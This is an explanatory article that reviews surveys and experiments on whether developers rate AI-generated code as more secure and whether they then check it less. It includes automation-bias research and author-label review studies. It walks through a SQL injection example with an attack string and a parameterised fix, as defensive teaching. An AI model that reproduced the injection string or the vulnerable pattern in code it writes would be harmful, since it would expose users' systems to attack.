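# Do developers believe AI-generated code is more secure than human-written code, and are they right?

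## What the belief is and how it can be measured

An AI coding assistant uses a language model to suggest, write or edit program code. The simplest assistants finish the line a developer is typing, while the most autonomous, called agents, carry out a whole task from a written instruction. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, launched a preview of its assistant Copilot in 2021. *Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, cites surveys in which well over 90 per cent of professional developers use AI coding assistants.

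AI-generated code, like human-written code, can contain vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit even if the program works correctly in ordinary use. Often the developer who accepted the code has to find them. Research and policy papers repeat the claim that these developers rate AI-generated code as more secure than human-written code, and that this rating makes them question the AI-generated code less.

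The two parts need different evidence. A rating is an opinion, which a questionnaire can record. Reduced questioning is a behaviour with an alleged cause, so a researcher would have to watch what developers do with code and then show that those who think highly of AI code check it less for that reason. Either part could be true without the other. A developer may think the assistant writes safer code than her colleagues do and still run every suggestion through a security scanner because her employer requires it. Another may have a low opinion of the assistant and accept its code unread because a deadline is close. Only examining the code can show whether developers are right about it.

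### Why running the code does not settle the matter

Developers mostly learn whether code works by running it on an input and comparing the output with what they expected. Security depends on how the code handles inputs they did not anticipate, from people trying to make the program misbehave.

Suppose that a website lets visitors sign up, and the developer needs a line that adds each new person to a database as an ordinary member. Programs address most databases in a language called SQL. One way to write the line, here in the programming language Python, is to join pieces of text:

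```python
query = "INSERT INTO users (name, role) VALUES ('" + name + "', 'member')"
cursor.execute(query)
```

If the visitor types Alice, the database receives `INSERT INTO users (name, role) VALUES ('Alice', 'member')` and stores a member with that name. The test passes, and it would pass for thousands of other names. Now a visitor types this into the name field:

```
Mallory', 'admin') -- 
```

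The joined text becomes `INSERT INTO users (name, role) VALUES ('Mallory', 'admin') -- ', 'member')`. The quotation mark after Mallory ends the name early, the next words set the role to admin, and the two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line, so the visitor gets an administrator account. This attack is called SQL injection, and the underlying weakness is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness that many studies use to classify flaws.

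A parameterised query closes the hole:

```python
cursor.execute("INSERT INTO users (name, role) VALUES (?, 'member')", (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder in the statement, and the program passes the name separately as a value. The database never reads the name as SQL, so the attacker's text just ends up as a member's name. Both versions pass the Alice test. A tester who happened to try O'Brien would crash the joined version, but the crash looks like a problem with apostrophes, so a hurried developer might fix only how the code handles apostrophes.

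Glas and colleagues give a longer example, in which ChatGPT wrote code that lets users upload files to a website. The code works, but it also lets a visitor write outside the intended folder, overwrite other files and upload malicious programs. They argue that less experienced developers judge the quality of code mainly by whether it runs. Because insecure code can still work, everyday use gives developers little feedback on security, and a mistaken opinion about it can last a long time. Developers have to base their opinion on the tool's reputation, the look of the code, or a careful reading by someone who knows what to look for.

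### Four measurements

Researchers have measured four things under the general heading of what developers believe about AI code.

- *Comparative belief* is a developer's stated view that AI-generated code is more, equally or less secure than human-written code. Surveys ask for it directly.
- *Self-assessed security* is a developer's rating of how secure their own finished solution is. Experimenters usually collect it after a programming task.
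- *Stated trust* is a developer's rating of how far they trust an AI assistant to produce secure code.
- *Reliance* is what a developer does with a suggestion: accept it unchanged, edit it, check it or reject it. Researchers take it from recordings, logs or direct observation.

A developer who thinks AI-generated code is more secure than the average programmer's code may still think both are insecure, and so report low trust in the assistant. Developers' answers also depend on whose code they compare it with, since a security specialist's code is a much higher standard than a new graduate's.

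Self-assessed security is a different measure, because developers rate a finished solution that mixes the assistant's suggestions with their own edits. A high rating may reflect trust in the assistant or satisfaction with having fixed its code. Participants in a control group, who work without an assistant, can also rate their code as highly secure.

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, uses a framework from social psychology to explain how trust leads to reliance. In this framework, beliefs inform attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. The review classes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of switching a system on also affect whether people use it. An operator may trust an automated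 system and intend to use it, but never do so.

Programmers show a similar gap between what they say and what they do. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) observed professional engineers coding with an assistant. None of them put a security requirement in the first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant danger in an interview.

### Calculating overconfidence

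Self-assessed security becomes more informative when somebody examines the code as well. Overconfidence is then a simple difference:

*overconfidence = share who believe their code is secure − share whose code is secure*

In an invented experiment, 50 developers in a control group write code without AI and 50 in another group write it with AI. In the control group, 30 developers believe their code is secure, but examiners find that only 20 of the 50 solutions are. The control group's overconfidence is therefore 60 per cent minus 40 per cent, or 20 percentage points. In the AI group, 40 developers, or 80 per cent, believe their code is secure. Whether they are more overconfident than the control group depends on how many of their solutions the examiners find secure.

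| Invented group | Believe their code is secure | Code is secure | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| AI group, if security stays the same | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| AI group, if security rises by 10 points | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| AI group, if security rises by 20 points | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Confidence is 20 points higher than the control group's in every version of the AI group. If the code is no more secure than the control group's, the whole rise in confidence is extra error. If security is 10 points higher, half the rise is error. If security is 20 points higher, the developers with the assistant are more confident because their code is better, and they are just as overconfident as the control group. The assistant's effect on overconfidence is the change in belief minus the change in security, so a study that reports only the change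 in belief can't show it.

The difference between the two shares can also hide errors that cancel out. If 25 of 50 developers believe their code is secure, and 25 solutions are secure, measured overconfidence is zero, even if every believer wrote an insecure solution. Lee and See describe a similar problem with trust by distinguishing calibration, the match between a person's trust and what a system can do, from resolution, how finely that trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A group can look well calibrated on average and have no resolution. Measured overconfidence also depends on where researchers set the threshold for "believes it is secure" on a rating scale, and on which flaws the examiners look for.

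### Automation bias and aversion to machine advice

The fear that people stop checking a machine's work is much older than language models. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from disuse, which means neglecting it. Misuse can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions, and false alarms commonly cause disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of automation at risk.

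Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An omission error is missing a problem because the system failed to flag it. A commission error is following the system's instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. A programmer would make an omission error by overlooking a missing input check that the assistant never mentioned, and a commission error by accepting the query built by joining text despite the database manual's advice against it.

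In Skitka's first experiment, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid, which failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. These students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. On average, they thought it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Even so, they missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for the students without an aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

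So people relied too heavily on an aid that they underrated. If developers accept AI code uncritically, that is therefore poor evidence that they think highly of it. Automation bias can cause a particular kind of mistake even when the aid improves overall performance. Students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, and the others to about 84.

The participants were students busy using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and the correct answer was always on their screen. Programmers have no gauge that reliably shows whether code is secure, and checking takes far longer than a glance. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports the tendency in experts as well as novices, and concludes that training and instructions do not prevent it.

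Other experiments have found the opposite. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which participants made forecasts from real data, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether a person's forecasts or a statistical model's would determine their bonus. The model outperformed the people in every study. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

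People can weigh identical advice differently depending on who they think it came from. In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues gave two groups the same stock-price forecasts and told one group that a human expert had made them. Dietvorst and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people give human input more weight. But Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report a preference for algorithmic over human judgement. They describe the earlier evidence as mixed and note, for example, that people relied on friends over recommender systems for books, films and jokes, which are matters of personal taste.

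None of this predicts whether developers will think AI-generated code is more or less secure than human-written code. The work on aversion suggests that visible mistakes matter, but an injection vulnerability in code that passes every test is not visible. Developers who see an assistant make ordinary bugs might trust it less to write working code but still trust it to write secure code. They could just as easily take those bugs as a sign that the code also has security holes.

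### How the claim entered policy writing

*Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports "early indications" that users perceive AI-generated code as more secure than human-written code. The paper calls this automation bias and warns that users may skip careful review and accept insecure code as a result.

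Two sources support the passage. In a 2023 survey by Snyk, a company that sells code-security tools, 76 per cent of 537 technology workers and managers rated AI code as more secure than human code. In an experiment at Stanford University, students with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than students without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The survey result measures a belief about AI code compared with human code, while the experiment's result measures students' confidence in their own code. Neither result measures how carefully anyone reviewed AI code, which is the behaviour that the term automation bias describes. Ji and colleagues acknowledge conflicting research on whether people with assistants write less secure code, but they cite nothing that tests the Snyk finding against another survey.

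Later in the report they write that several studies observed automation bias in human subjects, and cite the Stanford experiment and a 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues. But as they describe it earlier, the Pearce study tested 1,689 programs that Copilot generated and found about 40 per cent of them vulnerable. A count of flaws in a tool's output is not evidence of how people respond to the tool. Their list of questions for future research is more accurate on this point, because it includes how much automation bias programmers show when they use these tools.

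Fourteen months later, Glas and colleagues stated the claim without the hedge. They write that developers perceive AI-generated code as more secure or of higher quality simply because it comes from a seemingly intelligent system. They cite the same survey and experiment, then add, without a citation, that this perception makes developers less likely to question the results.

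## Surveys that ask developers which code is safer

Researchers were still repeating the claim in August 2026. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a paper about a system for detecting and repairing vulnerabilities, credits Ji and colleagues with documenting that developers rate AI-generated code as more secure than human-written code. Ji and colleagues took that comparison from a survey Snyk ran in October 2023.

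### Snyk's 2023 survey

Snyk's *AI Code, Security, and Trust* reports that 75.8 per cent of respondents said AI code is more secure than human code. It gives this result in one sentence, without a chart, though it includes charts for many of its 30 questions. The closest thing to the question's original wording comes from *The AI Security Report*, an episode of The Secure Developer, a podcast that Snyk sponsors. Simon Maple, one of the hosts, says the question was whether AI-generated code is more secure, less secure or as secure as the code respondents "would write". He then reports that three-quarters think it more secure than human code.

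Maple's co-host, Guy Podjarny, noticed that those are different comparisons and wondered how many respondents would have said that AI code was more secure than *their* code. If Maple described the question accurately, most respondents rated AI code as more secure than their own. If the question mentioned only "human code", they may have been comparing AI code with the work of their least skilled colleagues.

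Many of the respondents may not have written much code. Snyk surveyed 537 people in technology roles in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and let them choose every job title that applied. The most common were developer management (42.1 per cent), developer (37.6 per cent), IT management (30.9 per cent) and security management (30.7 per cent). The news site DevClass still attributed the result to "three quarters of developers".

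Snyk's report doesn't break down answers by role, so it doesn't establish what share of developers believed AI-generated code was more secure. About 202 of the 537 respondents called themselves developers, and about 130 of the 537 did not choose "more secure". If all 130 were developers, only 72 of the 202 developers, or 36 per cent, would have held the belief. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the published numbers don't rule it out. Answers did differ by role on a related question in Snyk's follow-up report, *Secure Adoption in the GenAI Era*, where top executives were more confident than other staff that their organisation was ready for AI coding tools.

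Snyk does not explain how it recruited the panel. Some 96 per cent of respondents' teams used AI coding tools. Both podcast hosts suspected selection bias, because people who agree to take a survey about AI tend to be interested in AI already. Snyk also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automated security scanning that the report recommends.

### Whether respondents contradicted themselves

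In the same report, 91.6 per cent of respondents said AI tools generate insecure suggestions at least some of the time. Snyk calls the two answers "seemingly contradictory" and blames groupthink.

The second figure is weaker than it looks. It seems to come from a chart showing how often respondents said they encounter "issues" due to AI-suggested code, a word that could cover any bug, even one unrelated to security. In the chart, 20.5 per cent answered "frequently", 35.9 per cent "sometimes" and 34.6 per cent "rarely". These add up to 91.0 per cent, so Snyk could only have reached roughly 92 per cent by including the people who rarely saw a problem.

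Even at face value, the two answers are compatible. At least 67 per cent of respondents must have given both, because 75.8 per cent gave one and 91.6 per cent gave the other. A respondent who believes that 20 per cent of pieces of AI code contain a vulnerability, against 30 per cent of pieces of human code, should say both that AI code is more secure and that AI tools sometimes produce insecure code. Podjarny made the same point on the podcast, saying that code can be a little more secure than human code and still have plenty of vulnerabilities. Concern about the security implications of AI coding tools, which 87 per cent reported, is also compatible with believing that AI code is more secure.

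Snyk has even weaker evidence for the second half of the claim, that a high opinion of AI code leads developers to question it less. Only 9.7 per cent of respondents said that their team automated at least three-quarters of its security scans. Most said that their team had changed its security practices because of AI, but the average organisation had made only about one change. Snyk suggests that believing AI code is more secure could explain why they did not change more, but it reports no comparison of how much checking believers and non-believers did, which it would need to test this explanation.

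Most respondents (79.9 per cent) also said that developers in their organisation bypass security policies at least some of the time to use AI tools. This probably shows less carelessness about code than it seems to. Podjarny suspected that most of these policies concerned confidential data, and that people were breaking them by using tools their employer had not approved.

Podcast host Podjarny asked whether developers were failing to verify the open-source components that AI tools suggest because they thought the generated code was secure. His co-host, Maple, didn't think so, since over half of respondents called insecure suggestions common. A few minutes later, Maple argued the reverse, that developers who think AI code is better than their own feel less need for tests. Both views are reasonable guesses, and the hosts did not settle the question.

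Snyk has since asked about AI and security again, apparently with a different question. According to *Snyk Survey AI Generating More Vulnerabilities in Code*, 77 per cent of 404 IT professionals said that AI tools improve code security, and 59 per cent worried that tools trained on general-purpose models would introduce vulnerabilities. A tool can improve security by finding flaws in code that people wrote, so the 77 per cent did not necessarily think that AI writes safer code. However, the business magazine Raconteur, apparently describing the same survey, called the respondents "software developers" and said they believed that AI tools "generate more secure code". It also mentions a Clutch survey in which more than half of senior developers said that language models already code better than most humans, which is an opinion about quality in general rather than security.

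### The Checkmarx survey of 2026

Checkmarx's *The Future of Application Security in the Era of AI* reports the opposite result. For this survey, the polling firm Censuswide questioned 2,350 developers, application security managers and chief information security officers in 14 countries between 10 and 30 March 2026, according to Checkmarx's press release. Checkmarx sells software that scans code for vulnerabilities, so it too benefits when readers worry about AI code.

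The headline figure in Checkmarx's report is 70 per cent, but accounts differ on what the 70 per cent said. The company gives one version in a blog post, *Just Launched*, and another on the report's download page. Press coverage adds three more, in *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI*, Anderson's *Devs know AI code is riddled with holes, but ship it anyway* (2026), and CSO Online's *Enterprises know AI-generated code is vulnerable; they're shipping it anyway* (2026).

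| Account | What the 70 per cent said | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Checkmarx, blog post | AI tools introduced more vulnerabilities in 2025 | Unclear: earlier years or human code |
| Checkmarx, download page | AI code introduced more vulnerabilities than manual code | Human-written code |
| *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI* | They are discovering more vulnerabilities; 31 per cent call the increase significant | Earlier periods |
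| Anderson | "Significantly more vulnerabilities" with AI-generated code | Probably human-written code |
| CSO Online | AI code generation created vulnerabilities in 2025 | None |

Only the download page plainly states a belief about how safe AI code is compared with human code. If 31 per cent called the increase significant, the other 39 per cent saw a smaller one, and Anderson's version overstates what those respondents said. The CSO Online version would be true even of someone who thought AI code much safer than human code, as long as they had seen it cause one vulnerability.

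Press accounts also differ on a second figure. Anderson writes that 30 per cent of developers knowingly ship vulnerable code, directly after reporting their view of AI code, so readers could easily assume that the vulnerable code was AI-generated. Checkmarx writes that 30 per cent ship code "hoping the vulnerability won't be found", and does not restrict this to AI code. *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI* lists that hope among the top reasons for shipping vulnerable code, along with a belief that other controls would reduce the risk and the need to meet a deadline (27 per cent). A much larger share of respondents, 75 per cent, admit to knowingly deploying vulnerable code often or sometimes.

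One Checkmarx finding links AI use to this behaviour. Among organisations where AI generates 1 to 20 per cent of production code, 14 per cent often deploy vulnerable code. The share rises with each band of AI use, to 47 per cent where AI generates more than 80 per cent. This is a correlation between two things respondents reported about their employers, and companies in a hurry might both use more AI and tolerate more known flaws. Because these organisations know about the vulnerabilities they ship, the pattern is not evidence that anyone overrates AI code.

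### Why the two surveys do not show a trend

Developers may well have become more sceptical of AI-generated code, but these surveys can't establish it, even though 76 per cent of respondents thought it was safer than human-written code in 2023 and 70 per cent took the opposite view in 2026.

The main obstacle to comparing these surveys is that "more secure" and "more vulnerabilities" can both be true. People usually judge security for a given amount of code, but the number of vulnerabilities also depends on how much code developers produce. Podjarny calculated on the 2023 podcast that if developers miss half as many flaws in a given amount of code but produce ten times as much, they create five times as many vulnerabilities. Such a developer could truthfully tell Snyk that AI code is more secure and tell Checkmarx that AI tools introduced more vulnerabilities.

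The samples also differ. Snyk's percentage covers everyone it surveyed, including managers, while Checkmarx attributes its 70 per cent to developers. This matters because people in different jobs can answer the same question differently. In the Checkmarx survey, 11 per cent of chief information security officers said their organisation had had no breaches in the past year, compared with 8 per cent of developers and 1 per cent of application security managers.

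Even successive editions of the same survey may not be comparable. Anderson notes that Checkmarx's respondents attributed 54 per cent of production code to AI one year and 49 per cent the next, a fall that would be surprising if it were real. He suggests that the sample, which had grown by 54 per cent, may explain it.

The two surveys' fieldwork took place nearly two and a half years apart, and "AI-generated code" meant something different in each. Snyk asked about code completion tools, while Checkmarx's respondents in 2026 attributed half of their production code to AI. Maple also thought in 2023 that the same survey might get quite different answers just six months or a year later.

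Sponsorship does not explain why the results point in opposite directions, because either company could have used either result to argue for more security tools. Snyk says developers trust AI code too much and need automated scanning. Checkmarx says they know about the vulnerabilities, ship them anyway and need better security tools built into their work. The companies' commercial interest shows more in how they present the numbers. For example, Snyk described people who rarely encounter issues as saying that AI tools generate insecure code.

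### How experience changes the answer

University researchers, who don't sell code scanners, have also asked developers which code is safer. For *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (2025), Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya ran a survey between May and July 2024. They recruited through their own networks, LinkedIn messages and conferences on software engineering and security. They received 196 responses and kept 105, after discarding 10 from suspected bots and 81 that were incomplete. About half of the 105 respondents did not describe themselves as professional developers. This group included students, hobbyists and freelancers.

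The researchers asked how confident respondents were in the security of AI-generated code "compared to code written by yourself". A quarter were somewhat or very confident, 32 per cent were neutral and 43 per cent lacked confidence. Only 1 per cent were very confident, while 11 per cent were not confident at all. The confident share is far below Snyk's 76 per cent, though respondents who met the researchers at security conferences were probably warier than most. The answer options also fit the question poorly, because somebody who trusts both AI code and her own, and thinks they are equally good, has no obvious option to choose.

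Small changes to the question changed the answers, even among the same respondents. When Kudriavtseva and colleagues asked about named tools without asking for a comparison, 34 per cent of ChatGPT users and 46 per cent of GitHub Copilot users were confident in the security of the tool's code. Nearly nine in ten respondents used ChatGPT, so the difference between its 34 per cent and the 25 per cent on the comparison question is unlikely to come only from who answered.

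Kudriavtseva and colleagues conclude that experienced developers trust AI code less than novices do. All the very confident respondents were juniors (students and people with up to two years' experience). Among juniors, 5 per cent (about two people) were not at all confident, compared with 14 per cent of people with three to five years' experience (about four) and 15 per cent of those with six or more (about five). The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and elsewhere in the paper they describe perceptions as consistent across levels of experience.

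The contrast was larger when respondents rated their own skill at writing secure code with and without AI tools. Overall, 20 per cent rated themselves higher with AI, 24 per cent lower and 56 per cent the same. Beginners' ratings changed in the opposite direction from veterans' ratings.

| Experience | Advanced, without AI | Advanced, with AI | Beginner, without AI | Beginner, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
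| Student or learning | 0% | 23% | 47% | 35% |
| Up to 2 years | 0% | 8% | 19% | 15% |
| 3 to 5 years | 28% | 28% | 13% | 21% |
| 6 to 8 years | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 to 11 years | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| More than 10 years | 70% | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that novices overestimate themselves because they know less about the flaws in AI code. They see this as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate their ability. As evidence, they report that self-rated skill without AI correlated almost perfectly with experience (0.94, where 1 is perfect), which they take as a sign that those ratings are reasonably objective. With AI, there was almost no correlation (−0.028).

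Both numbers make the link with experience look much stronger than it is. Ranking the six rows of the table by average rating reproduces each number exactly, so they describe six group averages, not 105 individuals. Averaging removes the differences between people in the same group.

The three-point scale exaggerates the pattern too, because developers who already call themselves advanced can't rate themselves any higher with AI, and beginners can't rate themselves any lower. If everyone had rated their skill with AI at random, novices would still have gone up on average and veterans down. Random ratings would not by themselves put half of the most experienced group at the bottom of the scale, but this group seems to have had only ten members. It's also unclear what veterans meant by a low rating. They might think that AI tools write insecure code, or just that they are new to using them.

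The researchers didn't examine any code, so the survey can't show whether the junior or senior developers were right. Sixty-one per cent of respondents said they were more cautious about deploying AI code than other code, and 44 per cent said they spent more time on security reviews of AI code than of their own. Senior developers were the least likely to report spending extra time, at 39 per cent, compared with 48 per cent of the middle group and 47 per cent of juniors. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust led to checking. However, juniors were also the most likely to deny spending extra time (29 per cent), and the differences did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Oh and colleagues surveyed a larger group of 238 people in connection with their work on deliberately insecure suggestions.

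### Distrust without checking

Sonar collected 1,149 online responses from professional developers around the world for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). According to Sonar's press release, 96 per cent of developers do not fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, yet only 48 per cent always check their AI-assisted code before committing it to the project's history. Sonar sells SonarQube, a code-checking tool, and promotes it in the report as the essential verification layer for AI code.

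The words "fully" and "always" in the two questions make the gap look as wide as possible. A developer who expects AI code to work 99 times out of 100 does not "fully" trust it, and one who skips a check once a month does not "always" check. The 52 per cent who do not always check may include many who check nearly everything. Yet ITPro reported in the headline of *So much for 'trust but verify'* that nearly half of developers don't check AI code, because checking it takes longer than reviewing a colleague's code. In Sonar's account, 38 per cent of developers said that reviewing AI code takes more effort, but they did not give this as a reason for skipping it. ITPro also cites a Cloudsmith survey in which 67 per cent said that they actively review code before deployment, a looser standard that produced a higher number.

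The trust question was about whether code works, so its results can't be compared with Snyk's or Checkmarx's results on security. TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* reports that 47 per cent of Sonar's respondents were concerned about small vulnerabilities and 44 per cent about severe ones. Sixty-one per cent agreed that AI code often looks correct when it isn't, and a quick glance would let such code through.

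The survey's wording is loaded, but its results still bear on the second half of the claim. If 96 per cent of developers do not fully trust AI code and 52 per cent do not always check it, then at least 48 per cent have some doubt and still sometimes skip the check. Like Skitka's students, who relied too heavily on an aid they underrated, these developers can let errors through without having a high opinion of the tool. Sonar did not report whether the developers with the strongest doubts checked more often, which would be a more direct test.

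Respondents to all of these surveys had to answer about AI code in general, and each could picture something different, from an autocompleted line to a whole application. Reviewers who rate AI-authored pull requests (proposed changes to a project) are at least judging a specific piece of code.

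## How developers judge code when told who wrote it

Experimenters can give reviewers the same code and change only what they say about its author. If reviewers who think an AI wrote the code rate it lower than reviewers who think a person did, the difference can't come from the code. This design is the most direct test of how developers think AI-generated code compares with human-written code.

### How a label experiment works

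Suppose that a researcher wants to know how author labels affect ratings of security. She takes one function written by a person and another written by an AI assistant, and shows each to two groups of reviewers. One group reads that a colleague wrote the function, and the other reads that an AI did, so half the labels are false. The reviewers then rate the function's security from 0 to 10. These are invented results:

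| Who really wrote it | Average rating with a "human" label | Average rating with an "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 6 | 5 |
| An AI assistant | 7 | 6 |

Reviewers rate either function one point lower when they think an AI wrote it, and they rate the AI's function one point higher than the person's under either label. A study that used only true labels would compare the person's function labelled "human" (6) with the AI's function labelled "AI" (6) and find no difference, because the reviewers' prejudice and the AI's better code cancel out. Ratings without labels would show which function looks more secure, but not what reviewers believe about AI code.

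Studies of real projects, like the study with only true labels, can't separate reviewers' reactions to who wrote the code from their reactions to the code itself. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The reviewers may have been more suspicious of AI code, or the AI code may have needed more discussion.

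Researchers also have to decide whether each reviewer sees one label or both. Showing both lets them compare the same reviewer's judgments under each label, which matters because reviewers differ greatly in strictness. But a reviewer who sees both labels can more easily guess the study's purpose and try to look fair.

### Labels and decisions to accept code

In the largest of these experiments, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision. Each participant saw a single label, which named either a human or an AI. The researchers also varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was correct.

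Singh and colleagues found no statistically supported effect of the authorship label on reviewers' decisions, although developers who think highly of AI code and therefore question it less should accept more incorrect revisions when code is labeled "AI". Reviewers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but the researchers found no statistical support for the idea that reviewers rely more on the author's reputation when code is hard to follow. The label may still have a small effect in either direction.

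In a 2020 study, Huang and colleagues showed 37 students code changes labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine-labelled changes slightly less often, according to a summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). The supposed machine author was an automated repair tool of a kind that predates modern language models, so the result may have little bearing on attitudes to today's assistants.

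### The eye-tracking experiment

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) studied how 32 practitioners from 20 organisations in two European countries read labelled code as reviewers. They had worked in the software industry for seven years on average. Twenty were software developers or engineers, and one was a security engineer.

Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, presented as pull requests, with up to ten minutes per file. The researchers adapted the files from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to make sure people had written the code. They planted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, in both labelled and unlabelled passages. They asked participants to imagine working for a company that let developers generate code with a fictional internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as they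 labelled that code.

For each participant, two of the files had one or two passages labelled as AI-generated, and the other two had none. The researchers rotated the labels and the order of the files, so a given passage was labelled for some participants and not for others. No passage had a "human" label, but the company's policy implied that a person had written anything unlabelled.

An eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than 200 milliseconds on one spot, and saccades, the jumps between them. Total fixation time measures how long someone spent looking at a passage. The researchers used the length of the jumps to measure how thoroughly someone read, since longer jumps suggest skimming.

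Participants looked at passages for longer when the label was present. The estimated effect was 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95 per cent interval 0.09 to 0.56), or about 39 per cent more fixation time (*e*^0.33 ≈ 1.39) before adjusting for differences between passages. The label added about 5 seconds to a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60 per cent) to a more complex passage of 25 lines. It made almost no difference for very short passages. The length of the jumps hardly changed, with an estimated effect of 0.01 (interval −0.07 to 0.10).

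Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on AI-labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. They base this on the length of eye jumps, which is a narrow measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a condition three times, or stops to work out what happens when a list is empty, may make jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people who fixated longer on buggy code tended to find more bugs. They did not measure how many of the planted faults participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

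The label also highlighted the passage and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the 32 participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check whether they matched. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from the highlighting or the prompt rather than from suspicion of AI. A "human" label with the same highlighting and a task description would have helped to separate these explanations.

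### What the reviewers expected from AI

In the interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had looked for different things in each. Those who trusted AI more expected its code to have fewer logical errors but more problems with readability and consistency, so they concentrated on these problems. Those who trusted it less expected more logical errors and checked the logic more carefully.

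One participant, a test manager with six years' experience, closely fits the claim about developers. This person trusted AI-generated code more than human-written code, expected people to make more logical errors, and reported not paying much attention to the labelled code unless there was time to spare. Yet eye tracking showed that the test manager spent longer on the two labelled files than on the two unlabelled ones. No participant saw the same file with and without a label, so the labelled files may have been harder. Even so, the recording contains no evidence that the test manager's trust in AI led to a quicker review.

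Most participants distrusted AI code to some degree. A game developer said that strangely complex code from a person probably has a reason, because someone made the effort to write it, but the same complexity in an AI-written function just looks strange. Reviewers may therefore see identical code as careful work or as a mistake, depending on who they think wrote it.

Earlier experiments also found that authorship labels affect what people pay attention to. Khojah and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at its tests when they thought a machine had written the change. In a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, 28 participants checked and repaired code that Copilot had generated. Rahman and colleagues report that telling the participants where the code came from increased some forms of checking and improved some aspects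 of performance.

Tang's participants were also unreliable at recognising machine-generated code without help, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). This limits how much a general opinion of AI code can affect reviews, because a reviewer who believes that AI writes safer code can only apply that belief to a pull request if she thinks an AI wrote it.

### What reviewers say about AI-authored pull requests

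Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, recruited from open-source projects and through LinkedIn. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and pull requests generated mainly by AI. They answered from experience, without looking at particular code, and 78 per cent had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests.

Asked about their initial trust in the correctness of the code, 64.9 per cent gave AI-authored pull requests a lower rating than human-authored ones, 24.3 per cent gave the same rating and 10.9 per cent gave a higher one. The typical respondent's rating was one step lower for AI. The gap was similar at all levels of experience in development and code review. Respondents also described different standards for approving the two kinds of pull request:

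| Answer | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Approve mainly once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval if part of the change remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Much of this distrust may come from the lack of a human author. The most common reason for trusting a human-authored pull request was the author's track record (77.9 per cent), and 72.5 per cent of respondents chose the author's familiarity with that part of the project. For AI-authored pull requests, the most common reasons were the size of the change (57.7 per cent) and the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI (57.5 per cent). Only 32.3 per cent chose the reputation of the AI tool. Unclear ownership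 would make 29.3 per cent stop reviewing an AI-authored pull request, against 14.6 per cent for a human-authored one. So a developer could think that AI and human code contain equally many errors and still trust the AI's pull request less, because nobody can explain it or take responsibility for it.

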